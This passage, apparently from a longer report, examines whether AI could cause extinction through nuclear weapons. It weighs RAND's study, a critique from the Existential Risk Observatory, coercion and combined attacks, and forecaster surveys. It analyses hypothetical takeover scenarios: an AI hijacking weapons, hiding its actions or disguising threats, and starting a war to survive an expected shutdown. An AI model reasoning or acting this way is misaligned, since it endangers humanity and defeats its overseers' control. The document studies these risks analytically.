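Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI could cause extinction or permanent collapse without any intention to harm. They point to organisational failure and competition to deploy AI, as well as misuse and misaligned systems. For nuclear weapons, their argument is stronger for mass casualties than for extinction, because some people would probably survive even if the world's whole arsenal were used.

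A commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet is less reassuring than RAND. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission examined 17 threats and found "extinction potential" this century in two, nuclear conflict and misuse of AI. It lists AI deployment of nuclear weapons as one way a nuclear conflict could start. The journal's editorial calls the likelihood of both dangers low, which is compatible with RAND's view that there would most likely be survivors.

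### The reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

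The bombing killed about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The same share of humanity today would be about a million people, far below the threshold for mass casualties. But the share that has to die before a country surrenders varies greatly. Japan surrendered after the atomic bombings had killed roughly 0.3% of its population, equivalent to more than 20 million people worldwide today. Both countries were also fighting enemies with large armies, and neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI with access to missiles but no soldiers or robots would find it much harder to occupy a country or enforce its orders.

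One reader objected that loss of control does not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answered that a ruler could order part of a population to kill the rest. That answer weakens Vermeer's broad claim that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, but it does not refute his narrower claim about nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons do not cause the extinction in this scenario.

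*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control and then to extinction, but it lists war between great powers as a separate risk.

The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict the actions of something much smarter than themselves, which might use methods they never considered. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion drawn from three methods, but even a superior intelligence would have only about 12,000 warheads to use.

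An argument that relies on unknown methods is also hard to test. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, told followers that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

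The Observatory's strongest point about nuclear weapons is that RAND, in its own study, treats deception of leaders and unauthorised control as serious risks, and denies that they are existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A risk that could kill billions deserves attention even if it is not existential.

The two sides also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits, but he supports AI safety research and smaller nuclear arsenals. The Observatory calls his approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible. Smaller arsenals would limit the damage from every route that uses existing weapons. But the cuts would have to be extremely deep to keep deaths below ten million, since a few dozen weapons on crowded cities could kill that many.

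### Whether an AI would harm itself

AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs. A nuclear war could destroy power grids and kill the people who maintain them. An AI that was trying to keep running would therefore have a reason to avoid nuclear war.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, attributes a version of this argument to one optimistic speaker. In the speaker's view, today's AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure, and superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can do so. If civilisation collapsed, a powerful AI would therefore stop running, while some people would survive. RAND's team likewise expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

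This is a good argument that a patient AI would not start a world war while it still needs people, but it is much weaker for smaller wars. The modelled war with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons kills 27 million people in India and Pakistan but would leave most of the world's data centres undamaged.

Self-preservation could even favour an attack if the AI expected its operators to shut it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI estimates its chance of surviving at 5% if it does nothing and 10% if it starts a war. If it cared only about survival, it would start the war. An AI might also start a war because its goal did not require it to survive, or because it misjudged how much damage the war would do.

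The argument also depends on how long AI needs people. If robots could run power stations and make computer chips, war would harm the AI less, so a patient AI might wait until they can.

None of this applies to mistakes by warning software, which has no interest in surviving. People who use AI to attack an enemy have their own reasons to fear retaliation, but the survival of their AI is unlikely to be a main one.

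### Whether threats would serve better than use

An attacker that wanted obedience would usually gain more by threatening to use a nuclear weapon than by detonating one, because the people it wanted to control and the workers who kept its computers running would still be alive. A government could use AI to plan such threats with its own weapons, and an AI acting for itself might try the same with weapons it had hijacked.

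It is hard to threaten credibly with hijacked weapons. The attacker would have to prove that it could launch them, and the proof would show the owners what to disconnect or repair. The attacker might have only hours before crews cut it off, whereas a government can threaten with its own missiles for decades. It might then have to choose between launching the missiles and losing control of them.

An AI that made threats would also reveal its hostility. RAND's team thought an AI would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed, and an open threat would give governments a reason to shut down the data centres it ran on. A threat disguised as another government's would keep the AI hidden but could start the war the AI wanted to avoid.

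Threats can also fail. In Payne's simulated crises, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. If each threat had an independent 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, ten threats would have a 40% chance of causing it at least once. So a preference for coercion makes deliberate mass killing less likely, but it could still lead to mass deaths if someone defied or misread a threat.

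### Combining nuclear weapons with other attacks

RAND's team examined each method separately but noted that a capable attacker might combine them. According to The Sociable, the team suggested that a disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors lived.

Nuclear weapons would add less to such an attack than it may seem. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 82 million people. If they lived in communities of 1,000, there would be 82,000 communities, or almost seven for every warhead in the world. If the disease killed 99.9%, there would be 8,200 communities, still about twice the number of deployed warheads. The attacker would come closer to killing everyone if survivors gathered in larger towns, but it would have to find those towns. It would also need working missiles after most of the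 crews and technicians had died.

The two attacks could partly offset each other. A nuclear war would stop most flights and trade, which might slow the spread of the disease. The disease would leave far fewer people to feed, and even under the worst famine estimate there would be food for 1.36 billion. But the war would also destroy hospitals and vaccine factories, and the survivors might lack the seeds, tools or skills to farm in the cold.

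The attacks need not happen at the same time. RAND's team warned that a much smaller population without a functioning society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction could then follow long after the war, even if the AI did nothing more.

An attacker could kill ten million people by starting a nuclear war, without using any other weapon, but a second attack could help start that war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months. Some experts consider that far-fetched. A smaller attack on power and communications during a nuclear crisis would be easier and could still make a warning of nuclear attack harder to check.

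### What forecasters expect

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) how likely a nuclear catastrophe was before 2045. They defined a catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people. The table compares their results with those of earlier surveys they collected. The yearly figures for 2024 assume a constant risk over 20 years.

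| Survey | Event | Group | Median | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | Same | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | At least ten million killed before 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.26% |
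| 2024 | Same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | Same | US public | 10% | 0.53% |

In the 2024 survey, the more worried participants often cited wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and weaker arms control. The less worried ones emphasised deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most nuclear states. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires, so their answers took some thought. But most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

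Experts put the risk five times as high as superforecasters did, and waiting is unlikely to show which group is right. Having no catastrophe before 2045 would be only about 1.04 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 5% forecast. The superforecasters' track record is limited evidence that their estimate is better, because they earned it on questions about the near future.

The superforecasters also gave similar answers for catastrophes of very different sizes. In 2022 they gave a yearly chance of 0.06% to an event that would kill over 800 million people. Two years later, they gave 0.05% to an event that would kill at least ten million. The second probability should be higher, since any event that kills over 800 million people also kills at least ten million. The two surveys had different participants and dates, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the answers are clearly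 too rough to support fine comparisons.

Historical records do not resolve the disagreement. The Lancet commission counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a launch, the yearly risk would be 0.33%, close to the experts' figure. The five best-known false alarms since 1949 give 0.065% on the same assumption, close to the superforecasters' figure. The result depends on what counts as a close call. Both calculations also estimate only the risk of a launch, which would not necessarily kill ten million people.

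### How much of the risk comes from AI

None of these medians separates AI's contribution from the rest of the risk, but some of the experts' other answers give hints. They thought that fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%, while superforecasters said 10%. The experts therefore presumably thought that accidents and errors made up at least a fifth of the risk. AI could account for some of that fifth, along with faulty equipment and human error.

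By contrast, the median forecast did not change when participants considered missile submarines becoming easier to detect, which is one of the main ways that AI might make leaders fear a first strike. They may have doubted the effect or thought that other weapons would still deter an attack.

Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would make a neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, an essential part of certain nuclear command functions by 2028. The functions included choosing targets and planning missile paths. The forecasters gave a 20% chance for the United States and 15% for China. These figures count adoption only if credible public reports confirm it by 2038, so they understate how likely the forecasters thought adoption was. One forecaster, for example,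 put the chance of American adoption at 60% but the chance of the public learning about it at only 35%. The figures also do not measure the chance that a neural network would cause a war.

Forecasts of extinction from AI are higher, but they give no separate figure for nuclear weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone could accept either figure and still think nuclear weapons would play almost no part. Vermeer's team doubted such predictions were useful for policy.

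To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare the risk with and without a particular use of AI. If that use raised the risk by a fifth, the experts' median would rise from 5% to 6%, much less than the four-point gap between experts and superforecasters. It would therefore be better to ask each participant for both probabilities and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues did this for political events. Their median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and that an Iranian nuclear weapon would raise it by half.
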